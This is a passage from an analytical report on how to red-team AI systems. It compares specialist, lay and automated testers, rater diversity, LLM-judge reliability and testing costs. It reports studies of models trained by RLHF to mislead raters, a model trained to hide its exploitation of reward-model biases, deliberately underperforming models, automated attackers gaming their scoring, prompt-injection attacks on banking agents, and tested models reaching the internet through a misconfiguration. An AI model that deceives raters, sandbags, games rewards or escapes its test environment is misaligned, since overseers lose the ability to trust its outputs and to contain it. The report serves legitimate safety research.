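A security specialist working alone might have recorded the flaws as harmless, and an AI specialist working alone might not have noticed them. An automated search with a narrower goal, such as getting the agent to send a particular email, would not have been directed at them. But nobody reports having given an automated attacker the same open-ended task, and the CAISI team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search. The case is good evidence for combining specialisms, but not that only people could have found the attack.

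### Wrong answers that look right

Finding a bad response is no use if the person who reads it approves it. Preference training might make this more likely, because a policy that earns reward for approval could learn to make its mistakes harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this idea with two small language models. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

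One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs. For each task, raters judged responses to 250 questions without knowing whether each response came from before or after preference training. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per answer. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code.

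| Task | Rise in approval after training | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong responses that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Rise of 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. In the first, the raters had only two answers to choose from, so their error rate of 58.5% was worse than chance. After training, the model often defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

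For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot study had checked programs by writing only a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The policy learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the raters' tests but still contained errors.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the 2024 study's code and argue that major bugs may explain much of the effect it reported, because they made the training unrealistic and prone to reward hacking. They fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute the general argument that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the 2024 study is now weak evidence that ordinary preference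 training makes errors harder to spot.

One of its findings doesn't depend on the disputed training. Before any preference training, raters accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers in the reading task. The correct answers came from groups of three to five readers with no time limit, who differed from the raters in time rather than specialist knowledge. A developer whose raters miss such errors should try giving them more time before hiring specialists. Extra time helps when the evidence is on the page, as in a reading test. It helps much less with a medical answer, which a layperson could read carefully and still not know whether the dose was safe.

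### How often LLM judges agree with specialists

Most developers use LLM judges to assess responses in bulk, so they need to know how often the judges agree with specialists. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two responses to questions in their own fields, with 25 questions per field. An LLM judge agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

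Specialists also disagree with one another, so these figures are less poor than they look. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts judged each of ten pairs of research reports written by AI systems. The LLM judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, the same figure as for the dietitians, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. The judge matched the experts' majority verdict on eight of the ten pairs.

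A simple model shows how well a judge could possibly do. Suppose one report in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this to 58% gives q = 0.7. A perfect judge would then agree with an individual expert only 70% of the time, so 68% is close to the best achievable score. If experts agreed with each other 90% of the time, a perfect judge would match an individual expert about 95% of the time, and a score of 68% would mean that the judge made many mistakes. An agreement rate therefore means little unless the study also measures how often experts agree with each other. The evidence on research reports is also thin, since the judge's 68% comes from 50 judgements and has a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 80%.

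Legal studies give mixed results. *AppellateGen* (2026) had four legal experts check an LLM judge's assessments of 50 generated appeal judgments. Agreement on whether the generated judgment got the outcome of the appeal right was 0.452 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 again means chance. The paper calls this substantial, though it is moderate on the usual scale. For quality scores, the rank correlation between the LLM judge and the experts ranged from 0.453 for consistency with the facts to 0.770 for consistency of the verdict. A high rank correlation means that they put the judgments in a similar order, but they could still disagree about which ones are acceptable. For example, an LLM judge that scored every judgment two points too high would have a perfect rank correlation and could still pass work that a lawyer would reject.

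*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification* (2026) found weaker agreement on a different task, in which language models judged whether passages picked out by software adequately explained predictions about European Court of Human Rights cases. The models reached at most fair agreement with a legal expert (kappa between 0.2 and 0.4). This estimate is unreliable because the study covered only 30 documents and compared the models with a single expert. The models also often disagreed with each other about the same document.

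None of these studies measured how often a judge misses a rare, harmful response, which is what a red team most needs to know. Overall agreement can be high even when the judge misses every harmful response. If three answers in a hundred are dangerous, a judge that labels all hundred safe will agree with a perfect specialist 97% of the time. To find what the judge missed, specialists have to read some of the responses it passed in each subject where a mistake could do serious harm.

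Subject knowledge may also help testers think of attacks. According to VentureBeat, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks during OpenAI's pre-launch testing of ChatGPT Agent, and 16 of the attacks exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. But there was no comparison group of lay testers or automated attackers, so it is unclear how much the testers' knowledge of biology contributed to this result.

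### Knowing how the model is meant to behave

A tester who knows a system's rules and design can aim at its weakest points. OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal guidance on biological misuse, prototypes of its safeguards, and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. The institute's team, which combined biosecurity and red-teaming specialists, could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse. The team produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described configuration errors that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI says some of these failures would have been much harder to find without the special access and the team's technical skill.

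Much of this knowledge could also help an automated attacker. One defence that Nasr and colleagues attacked runs the model a second time on a harmless request and checks whether it takes the same actions. Their automated attacker beat this defence 76% of the time when given no information about it, and 95% of the time when given full details of how it worked. If developers can write down what an insider knows, giving that document to an automated attacker may be cheaper than training more insiders.

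Instructions for finding a fault are harder to write when nobody has described the fault. Anthropic tested this in 2025 with a blind auditing game. Its researchers trained a model to exploit systematic biases in reward models and conceal that it was doing so, and four teams then investigated it (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). The training involved 52 biases. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that not all of the teams succeeded, even after tens of researcher-hours.

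Expertise did not guarantee success in a second game either. Auditors received five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, and had to identify those two and the benchmarks affected. Unlike auditors in ordinary testing, they had been told there was something to find, but they classified only one of the five models correctly.

Kocher and colleagues propose an automated aid. Their method compares logits, the raw scores behind a model's token probabilities. It runs the same ordinary text through a model before and after fine-tuning and calculates, for each token v and context x,

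change(v, x) = logit after fine-tuning − logit before

It then lists the tokens that most often show the largest increases. On models with planted biases, one pass produced words related to about a third of the biases, even though the text was unrelated to those biases. An auditing agent built on GPT-5 was better at identifying what a model had been fine-tuned on when the researchers also gave it the word lists.

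A word list is only a clue. In one test, the researchers used a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes and about comments in Python code. The method produced lists of baking and coding words, which reveal the topics but not that the facts are false. To find the errors, an auditor would have to question the model about baking and either know enough to spot them or check its answers against a reliable source. The method also needs the logits of both versions of the model, which outside testers often cannot get.

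Knowing a model well may matter most when its behaviour changes without breaking any explicit rule. For example, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the sycophantic GPT-4o update was slightly off. Such impressions can reveal a failure that no existing test covers, but they can also be wrong, so testers need a way to turn them into specific tests.

### The case for relying on automation

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest statistical argument against manual testing. It analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a platform where people practise attacking AI systems. Automated approaches succeeded in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for manual ones, and did better on most of the 30 challenges. Users who relied entirely on automation succeeded in 76.9% of cases, compared with 63.1% for those who combined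 it with manual work. On this evidence, human involvement seems to make an attack less likely to succeed.

Attacking models have also improved as language models have become more capable. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned attackers not to refuse, then tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Success correlated more strongly with scores on the social-science questions than with scores on the science and maths questions.

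What matters against any particular target is the gap between the two models. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (capability gap)

where p is the attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that succeed within 25 attempts, and a and b are constants for that target. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step by which the target gains on the attacker cuts the odds to a third. A success rate of 90% would then fall to 75%, 50% and 25% over the next three steps. Success falls slowly at first and then quickly once the target overtakes the attacker. A person's ability stays roughly fixed while targets improve, so the researchers predict that human attackers will become steadily less effective.

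Automated attackers can pursue goals they have not trained on. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker built at NVIDIA. A person states a goal in ordinary language, and a large model writes specific examples of it, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for judging success. A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, then trains by reinforcement learning on several such goals. The trained model attacked more successfully than its untrained version, including on goals held out of training. If this works widely, developers will not need a new specialist attacker for every new threat.

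### Testing that case

The Crucible percentages are the share of user-challenge pairs in which the user ever solved the challenge. The success rate for individual attempts was just 1.97%. Only 347 pairs, about 5% of the total, involved any automation.

Users chose whether to automate, and those who could write an attack program were probably more skilled and more committed than the average visitor. Mulla and colleagues' method of classifying sessions strengthens this selection effect. Their first rules labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so a person who gave up after two attempts counted as a manual failure. A trained classifier and LLM judges then handled the less obvious cases.

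Automated sessions contained 472.5 attempts on average, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. If every attempt had the same 0.2% chance of success, a session of eight attempts would succeed 1.6% of the time and one of 472 attempts about 61% of the time. Automated sessions could therefore succeed much more often without using better attacks, though being able to make many attempts with little effort is still an advantage.

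Another selection effect works in the opposite direction, making automation look worse than it is. As Mulla and colleagues point out, people have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes, so automated attempts were concentrated on harder problems. The same effect may also explain why mixed approaches did worse than purely automated ones, since many users probably turned to automation only after failing by hand. It is impossible to tell from the data which bias is larger, and therefore how much a given user would gain by automating.

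Crucible also defined every goal in advance. Users typically had to extract a secret string of characters, and software confirmed each success with a signed token. Nobody had to decide what would count as a failure or whether a response was harmful. The platform therefore tested people and programs only on the part of red-teaming that suits programs best.

The study by Panfilov and colleagues has the same limitation. It used 50 harmful requests from HarmBench and the benchmark's own automated judge, and it did not test any people. Its forecast represents a human attacker by a score of 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, although someone who answers academic questions well may be poor at manipulating a chatbot. The forecast also assumes that the person works alone, but a tester who uses the latest models as assistants becomes more capable as those models improve. Early Llama models resisted attacks far better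 than their test scores predicted, which suggests that heavy safety training can matter as much as general capability.

Some of the attackers' skill came from people. Panfilov and colleagues note that automated attackers of this type rely on instructions with examples chosen by humans. People also invented some strategies that automated methods had not found, including attacks spread over several messages, and these worked on many models once known. Programs with access to a model's internals, however, find effective but unnatural inputs that human testers often miss.

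NVIDIA's attacker can pursue a new goal, but someone still has to specify it. Padmakumar and colleagues chose their goals from garak, an open-source tool for testing language models, and used its detectors to measure success on the held-out goals. They warn that an attacker trained against a general safety classifier might learn only to elicit profanity, even if the classifier also recognises other harms. They add that such classifiers have been trained on few examples of newer dangers, such as malware or data theft by an agent, and are likely to detect them poorly.

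Nasr and colleagues' automated attackers exploited flaws in their scoring, as OpenAI's did. One was supposed to make a model say a particular phrase, but it earned a high score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand to exclude such cases. In the contest, human judges also had to settle appeals when the automatic check had failed.

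### Dividing the work

A developer can leave most attacks to a program when the goal is precise and software can confirm success, as with a leaked password or a forbidden action by an agent. Crucible and GPT-Red both support this. The program can also repeat the attacks on every new version of a model. Developers also don't need specialists to judge failures that anyone can see, such as gibberish that receives a high reward. Raters who have the evidence in front of them may need only more time to judge it.

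Experts are most useful before and after the search. Beforehand, they can identify which outcomes would do real harm in their field and what evidence would prove that they had occurred. Afterwards, they should judge the responses whose danger depends on facts a layperson cannot check, and a sample of those the LLM judge labeled harmless. The agreement studies are too small to show how large that sample should be, but they give no reason to trust an LLM judge in a new subject without having experts review such a sample.

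The evidence is less clear on who should look for entirely new kinds of failure. CAISI's testers found one by combining two kinds of expertise, which favours mixed teams over a single type of expert. But expert teams in the auditing games often failed, and automated methods have improved since most of these studies. A fairer test would give specialists, lay testers and an automated auditor the same budget and the same access to a model with an undisclosed fault, then have independent specialists confirm what they found. Until someone runs such a test, developers have good reason to use both people and programs for open-ended searches and to record which found each failure.

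## Choosing a varied pool of testers and raters

Testers who share a background can miss the same failures, whether they are experts or a large group of crowdworkers. *STAR*, a study from Google DeepMind, notes that most testers in earlier red-teaming exercises were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and that very few published exercises recorded who the testers were.

### Why a larger pool can repeat the same mistake

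Suppose raters score how harmful a response is, and a correct score exists. Each rating contains a bias b that everyone in the pool shares, plus an independent random error with standard deviation s. Averaging n ratings shrinks only the random part, so the expected squared error of the average is

b² + s²/n

With b = 0.5 and s = 1, five raters give an error of 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45. A hundred raters give 0.26, and adding more raters can't bring the error below 0.25.

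If the hundred raters are instead split equally between a group with a bias of +0.5 and a group with a bias of −0.1, the average bias falls to +0.2. The expected squared error is then 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, less than a fifth of what it was. But variety helps only if the groups err differently. If the second group's bias were +0.4, the error would still be about 0.21.

Although the average is better, the two groups' scores still differ by 0.6. A response could pass on the pooled score even if one group consistently rates it as harmful. With 50 raters in each group, the standard error of the gap is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, so a gap of 0.6 is unlikely to be chance. With five in each group, the standard error is 0.63, and the same gap could easily be chance.

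A majority vote can hide even more. If a tenth of raters always recognise a certain harm and the rest never do, a random panel of five has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of including at least one rater who recognises it, but less than a 1% chance of including a majority who do.

When testers search for failures, only one of them has to find each failure. Suppose 10% of testers can recognize a particular failure, and each of those finds it half the time. A randomly drawn tester has a 5% chance of finding it, and 20 such testers find it with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A pool with no one who can recognize the failure will never find it, however large it is. If the developer makes sure that five of the 20 can recognize it, the probability rises to about 97% (1 − 0.5^5), but the developer has to know which people to look for.

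### How much safety ratings differ between groups

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, had 637 people rate 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Raters used a five-point scale to score how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

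Differences between groups were real but small on average. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest, a difference that is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. When raters judged how harmful others would find the image, the figures for gender and ethnicity fell to 0.52 and 0.53. Asking raters to predict other people's reactions will therefore hide some of the differences that a varied pool could reveal.

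Small average differences can still change verdicts on particular images. The researchers repeatedly drew five ratings per image from one group and five from everyone else, as a safety team with a small panel might. Among the 450 images that concerned bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 (about 5–6%) that the remaining raters passed. White raters tended to pass 17 that the others flagged.

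In the study by Rastogi and colleagues, raters trained in a written safety policy missed many of the bias images that the varied pool rated as harmful, as did two automated classifiers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the trained raters were applying a policy while the others were reporting their own reactions. The researchers also counted the higher of each person's two scores, which makes the varied pool look more sensitive. They didn't know the trained raters' demographics, so they couldn't separate the effect of policy training from that of background. They had also chosen images that split earlier raters, so people probably disagree less about ordinary content.

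DICES, a 2023 dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, has two parts. One has 123 raters for each of 350 conversations, according to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026). The other has 990 conversations and 173 raters, balanced by gender and between the United States and India, with an average of 72 responses per question, according to *SimBench* (2025). *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which analyses how far rater groups account for polarised opinions, reports that most items in both parts are not polarised. Two datasets on toxicity and hate speech contain many more polarising items. A developer with a limited budget should therefore use the most varied panels for subjects on which people are likely to be divided.

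Language models are so far a poor substitute for the missing raters. When Rastogi and colleagues told a 4-billion-parameter model which group to represent, the rank correlation between its ratings and that group's rose from about 0.02 to 0.23. Larger models may do better, but the researchers did not test any.

### Matching people to the group under attack

STAR tested whether people judge attacks on their own group differently than outsiders do. Its 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a language model in January 2024. A program generated each tester's instructions, which specified the safety rule to break, the kind of use to imitate and how hard to push. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group by race, gender or both. Raters who belonged to the target group judged most of these conversations, and outsiders judged some for comparison.

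| Rule tested | Group members who found the rule broken | Outsiders who found the rule broken | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

Group membership made a clear difference for hate speech but no statistically significant difference for stereotypes. The raters' written reasons suggest that group members and outsiders also looked for different things. Group members more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model did not challenge a user's offensive remark, and to accept a refusal or disclaimer as sufficient. STAR had no independent standard of harm, so the higher rate among group members shows that they were more sensitive, but not necessarily more accurate.

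Among testers, members of the target group carried out about half the attacks, and their success rate did not differ significantly from that of outsiders. But every tester had been told which group to target and which rule to break, so the result provides little evidence about who would have thought of the attack without instructions. The 20-tester calculation assumes that people differ in whether they would think of it.

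The instructions strongly influenced what the testers covered. When the researchers grouped similar conversations from several red-teaming exercises, 645 of 3,976 STAR conversations fell into a cluster about racism, compared with 75 of 3,767 from Anthropic's exercise. Some gaps in coverage remained because the researchers could not recruit enough non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men. Combinations of race and gender matter because the model was more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped text about some groups of non-white women than race and gender considered separately would predict. A pool balanced by race and by gender can therefore still include nobody from an affected group.

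### Testing in regional languages and cultures

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an exercise on cultural bias in Asia. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology took part from nine countries, and 308 people joined a later online round. They tested four models in English and regional languages, writing as ordinary users would instead of trying to trick the models.

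Before testing began, the specialists chose the biases of greatest concern in their own countries. The organisers started from BBQ, a benchmark of social biases in the United States. Indian participants added caste, which BBQ does not cover. BBQ also omits prejudice based on which part of the country a person comes from, which participants from five of the nine countries prioritised. The Vietnamese team pointed out that age bias in Vietnam tends to favour the old over the young. A tester who worked only from the American list would have overlooked these problems.

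Local knowledge also helped people recognise failures in responses that looked harmless to outsiders. One model wrote a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners and gave the illegal gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. The text never mentions ethnicity, but a Singaporean reader would see three familiar stereotypes. A Thai tester gave another false, insulting meaning for an idiom, and the model repeated it. The idiom usually describes a clever or experienced person, so only someone who knew it could recognise the error.

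In the main exercise, testers flagged 2,209 responses, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased. They accepted 49.2% of the flagged responses in English and 67.2% of those in regional languages. These percentages, which IMDA calls success rates, are shares of flagged responses rather than of all attempts, so they do not measure how often the models failed. Safeguards may be weaker outside English, as IMDA suggests, but some of the gap could also come from different scoring standards, because IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English responses and an annotator from each country scored the regional ones. The testers' greater fluency in their own languages could also have contributed.

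Local annotators can be wrong too. They flagged one response for ignoring other regions when it suggested cities in Bihar to a man from that Indian state who was looking for a partner. IMDA notes that people there often look for a partner from a similar culture, so the suggestion may have been reasonable. Some testers forced a model to choose between two groups and treated its choice as prejudice. IMDA suspects that the model may have just picked the first group named, which a tester could check by reversing the order.

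A second exercise avoided most of these problems of judgement. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes how more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. An attack succeeded if the participant obtained the secret, so the outcome was clear. IMDA reports that protection varied across languages. One participant needed more than an hour to get the data out of an app in English but got it immediately in Khmer. That is a single case, but the result doesn't depend on anyone's idea of harm. Language skills helped people find the failure, and recognising it required no cultural knowledge.

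### Preferences across countries

Preference datasets matter more directly for reward models, because developers can train on them. PRISM (2024) contains the preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants first filled in a survey about themselves and wrote a few sentences on how an AI system should behave. They then talked to language models and rated up to four responses to their opening message. The researchers recruited 300 people each for Britain and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity.

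PRISM covers 75 countries, but *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a competing dataset, criticises it as too Western and lacking in value diversity, and considers its samples too small for training country-specific versions of a model. *PLURAL* has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil. Community Alignment has more even after filtering, with 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil. Row counts can overstate how widely a dataset samples a country, however, because ten comparisons from one person still show only that person's preferences.

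The choice of responses matters as well as the choice of raters. If two candidate responses express the same values, a traditional rater and a secular one may pick the same response and wrongly appear to agree. *MixDPO* (2026) similarly attributes the diversity of preferences in a dataset both to its raters and to the values its prompts bring out. Sorting responses by the values they express is difficult. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, an LLM judge matched hand labels in 86% of 120 comparisons on a scale from traditional to secular values, and in 78% on a scale from survival to self-expression.

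### When reward models score dialects differently

Reward models can also treat groups of users differently. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared how reward models handle African American Language and mainstream white American English. On texts in African American Language, the models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences. They often gave those texts lower scores than matching mainstream versions, and steered conversations towards mainstream English even when the user wrote in the dialect.

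A later study found a less consistent pattern. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight of the ten scored the two versions differently by a statistically significant amount. But the preferred dialect depended on the task:

| Type of problem | Standard English score minus dialect score |
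|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Maths | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The four figures average only +0.06, so a tester who reported a single number could have concluded that the reward models were nearly neutral. Training also reversed one model family's preference, from +0.41 before instruction tuning to −0.19 afterwards. All the effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

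Yang's measurements are also weaker evidence of harm in training than they may seem, because they compare scores for the same answer to two different prompts. Training depends only on score gaps between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for dialect prompts would not change which response wins. The difference between prompts could still matter when developers compare scores across prompts, such as when choosing training data. Mire and colleagues' finding that reward models agree less with human choices bears more directly on training.

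Neither study shows that a narrow pool of raters caused the differences. Yang found that ordinary language models predict dialect text less well after pre-training, before any rater is involved. So adding dialect speakers to the pool may not be enough to remove the bias, but they are still needed to test for it. Some of Yang's paired texts came from software that applies grammatical rules, and Yang recommends that future tests use texts from native speakers, checked by their communities.

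### Building the pool

A developer should start with the failure it is looking for and ask which differences between people could affect whether they find or recognise it. The relevant difference may be membership of the targeted group for hate speech, language for leaks of protected data, and region, religion or caste for biased advice about jobs or marriage. A workshop with local people, like those held before the first Singapore exercise, can reveal categories that the developer would not have listed.

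Recruiters should then set a minimum number of people for each relevant group, including groups defined by a combination of traits if the failure depends on that combination. A random or census-matched sample is useful for estimating what the public thinks, but it will contain few people from any small minority, and a red team looking for rare failures may need far more of them.

Developers need to keep each person's ratings, along with whatever that person has agreed to disclose about their background, because they cannot recover individual ratings from an average. Anthropic's widely used dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness has no demographic labels, as *MixDPO* notes, so nobody can use it to check whether different demographic groups wanted different things. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds the same limitation in some international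 data. GlobalOpinionQA emphasises how a country's answers are distributed, while PRISM keeps details of each participant.

Results should then be reported by group, with the number of raters and margin of error for each. Comparing many groups makes it more likely that some differences will appear by chance. In the image study, raters with several combinations of traits seemed to hold distinctive opinions, but most of these differences were no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

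Finally, before anyone sees the ratings, the developer has to set a rule for who resolves disagreements. Otherwise it could choose whichever rule makes the model look safer. In STAR, two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their ratings were two or more points apart, a third person with the same relevant background read both explanations and gave a third rating. The researchers kept all three ratings, so a later reader can apply a different rule.

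### Error or information

Researchers who want one correct label per response tend to treat disagreement as error, sometimes with good reason. Raters get tired, click at random or misread the instructions. Some of STAR's raters disagreed only because the rules did not say whether a fictional story containing a stereotype counted as a violation. More careful training or a clearer rule can remove such disagreements, and recording them as differences in values would be misleading.

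Others reply that discarding disagreement also discards evidence of harms that only a minority of raters recognise. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* tries to separate the possible causes of disagreement by fitting a model to each rater's labels to show which features of a response seem to drive that rater's verdicts. Applied to DICES, the method pointed to mistakes by raters, ambiguities in the policy and systematic differences in priorities between demographic groups. A developer can retrain careless raters and rewrite ambiguous rules, but should record both verdicts when people understand the rule and still disagree.

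A cheaper check is to clarify the rule and have the same people rate the response again without seeing their earlier answers. If the disagreement disappears, it probably came from confusion. If it persists and people give consistent reasons, it more likely reflects a real difference of opinion. Persistent disagreement doesn't show who is right, though, since people can also be consistently wrong about a fact.

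### Whether demographic categories are the right ones

Demographic categories are convenient because recruitment services can select people by them, and the image study shows that they predict some verdicts. But they predict any one person's verdict poorly. The probability that a Black rater gives a higher harm score than a white rater is 0.57, only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. Rastogi and colleagues also divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.04 for both women and the youngest raters, so members of these groups agreed with each other only slightly more than with outsiders.

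Narrower groups sometimes did better. The ratio was 1.39 for the youngest Black raters, one of the few results that remained significant after correction. This supports recruiting by combinations of traits, though each added trait multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer people in each.

Developers can instead group people by their values or experience. The SPICA dataset divides Americans by political party and by whether they regularly take part in religious services. PRISM participants described their values in their own words, and Rastogi and colleagues suggest testing whether such profiles predict safety ratings better than demographics do. Defenders of demographic categories can argue that developers don't know a stranger's values until they ask, and that hate speech targets people for their group, whatever their values. A developer can combine both approaches by recruiting by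 demographics and language, asking everyone about their values and experience, and then checking which of these best explains the ratings.

### Whether a broad pool dilutes expertise

Averaging scores can dilute expertise when a question has a factual answer. Suppose one unbiased specialist joins nine laypeople who share a bias of 0.5. The average bias is 0.45, so the pooled score is almost as wrong as the laypeople's, and adding more laypeople makes it worse. This is a strong argument against letting a varied crowd vote on whether a drug dose is safe.

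A varied pool can include people who aren't qualified to judge every question, because each question can go to those who are. STAR sent medical conversations to medical professionals, conversations about public affairs to fact-checkers, and most attacks on a demographic group to members of that group. DeepMind's researchers count experience of being targeted as a form of expertise. This experience may not make someone an authority on every insult, and STAR's members of the same group did sometimes disagree. Doctors have the same limits, and in both cases the remedy is to ask several qualified people and record their reasons.

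Cultural specialists may also know little about AI. The Singapore organisers did not expect theirs to know how to test a language model, so they gave them training, example strategies and time to practise. Teaching cultural specialists to test a model is probably easier than teaching an AI engineer the unwritten prejudices of nine countries.

### Whose verdict should set the reward

Keeping several verdicts in a report costs little, but a reward model usually has to turn them into a single score. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A and 40% prefer response B. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these choices exactly gives A a score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, above B. If training maximises the score minus β times the drift from the starting policy, the best policy multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by

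e^(score gap / β)

With β = 0.1, that is about 57. A policy that started out producing the two responses equally often would produce A about 98% of the time after training, even though the reward model correctly recorded only a 60% majority for A.

Some people accept this result because a product needs predictable behaviour and a majority view is at least a public standard. But this is only a majority of the raters the developer happened to recruit. Reweighting the raters to match the users would help, but small groups would still be outvoted almost every time.

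STAR argues that the people most directly affected by hate speech or stereotypes should have priority in judging it. This protects minorities from being outvoted on insults aimed at them. It works less well when a response affects several groups in conflicting ways, or when it is unclear which group is most affected. A developer would then need another rule, such as a written policy with a named person to apply it.

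*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) instead trains a separate reward model for each of seven countries, using data from PRISM and holding back some participants for testing. It also checks whether each model ranks answers to survey questions as people in that country do. With separate models, one country's preferences need not override another's. But a country's majority can be prejudiced against its own minorities, and a reward model that learned the stereotypes listed in the Singapore workshops would be accurate but harmful. Supporters can reply that a developer could keep common rules against abuse and let country-specific rewards govern only matters such as tone, customs and contested opinions. Someone would still have to decide where to draw that line, and collecting more ratings would not settle it.

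## Cost, access and when to stop

Few red-teaming studies publish what their testers cost. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) give enough detail in *Render Before Reading* to work out a budget. They tested Pictionary, a defence against prompt injection that turns text from outside sources into an image before the model sees it. Models can read the image but are less likely to follow instructions in it.

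### The price of a failure

The researchers hired seven expert red-teamers through a specialist company. The experts worked 144 hours in total, at a cost of about $20,000. They attacked AI agents carrying out banking tasks, and could see each agent's reply and the tools it called. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked against at least one of four models, with or without the defence.

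That is about $139 an hour, $7 a submission and $52 a success, with 13% of submissions succeeding. But many of the 386 successes broke the same scenarios. The researchers replayed all of them against each model in 42 scenarios, and later added attacks from two automated methods:

| Model | Scenarios broken by the experts' attacks | After adding automated attacks | All attacks, with Pictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
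| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 11.9% |

Without the defence, the experts' attacks broke 75 of the 168 combinations of model and scenario, at a cost of about $267 per failure. Only six of the 75 involved Opus 4.7, so a developer testing only its strongest model would probably pay far more per failure. The automated attacks added nothing against the two strongest models, but the researchers had developed those attacks against weaker models.

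The $20,000 also excludes much of the work. The scenarios came from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark whose software checks whether an attack achieved its exact goal, such as a transfer to a particular account. Medical advice has no such check, so specialists would have to review the results. If two specialists each spent ten minutes on every success at the same hourly rate, this would add about $17,900. Having one specialist read a tenth of the 2,508 failed submissions, in case the software had missed something, would add another $5,800. The developer would then have to repair the faults and repeat the tests.

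Building a safe test environment also costs money, and mistakes in it can harm outsiders. Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills for OpenAI, meant to run its tests without internet access. OpenAI reports that a misconfiguration let the models reach the public internet.

### Contests, employees and trained attackers

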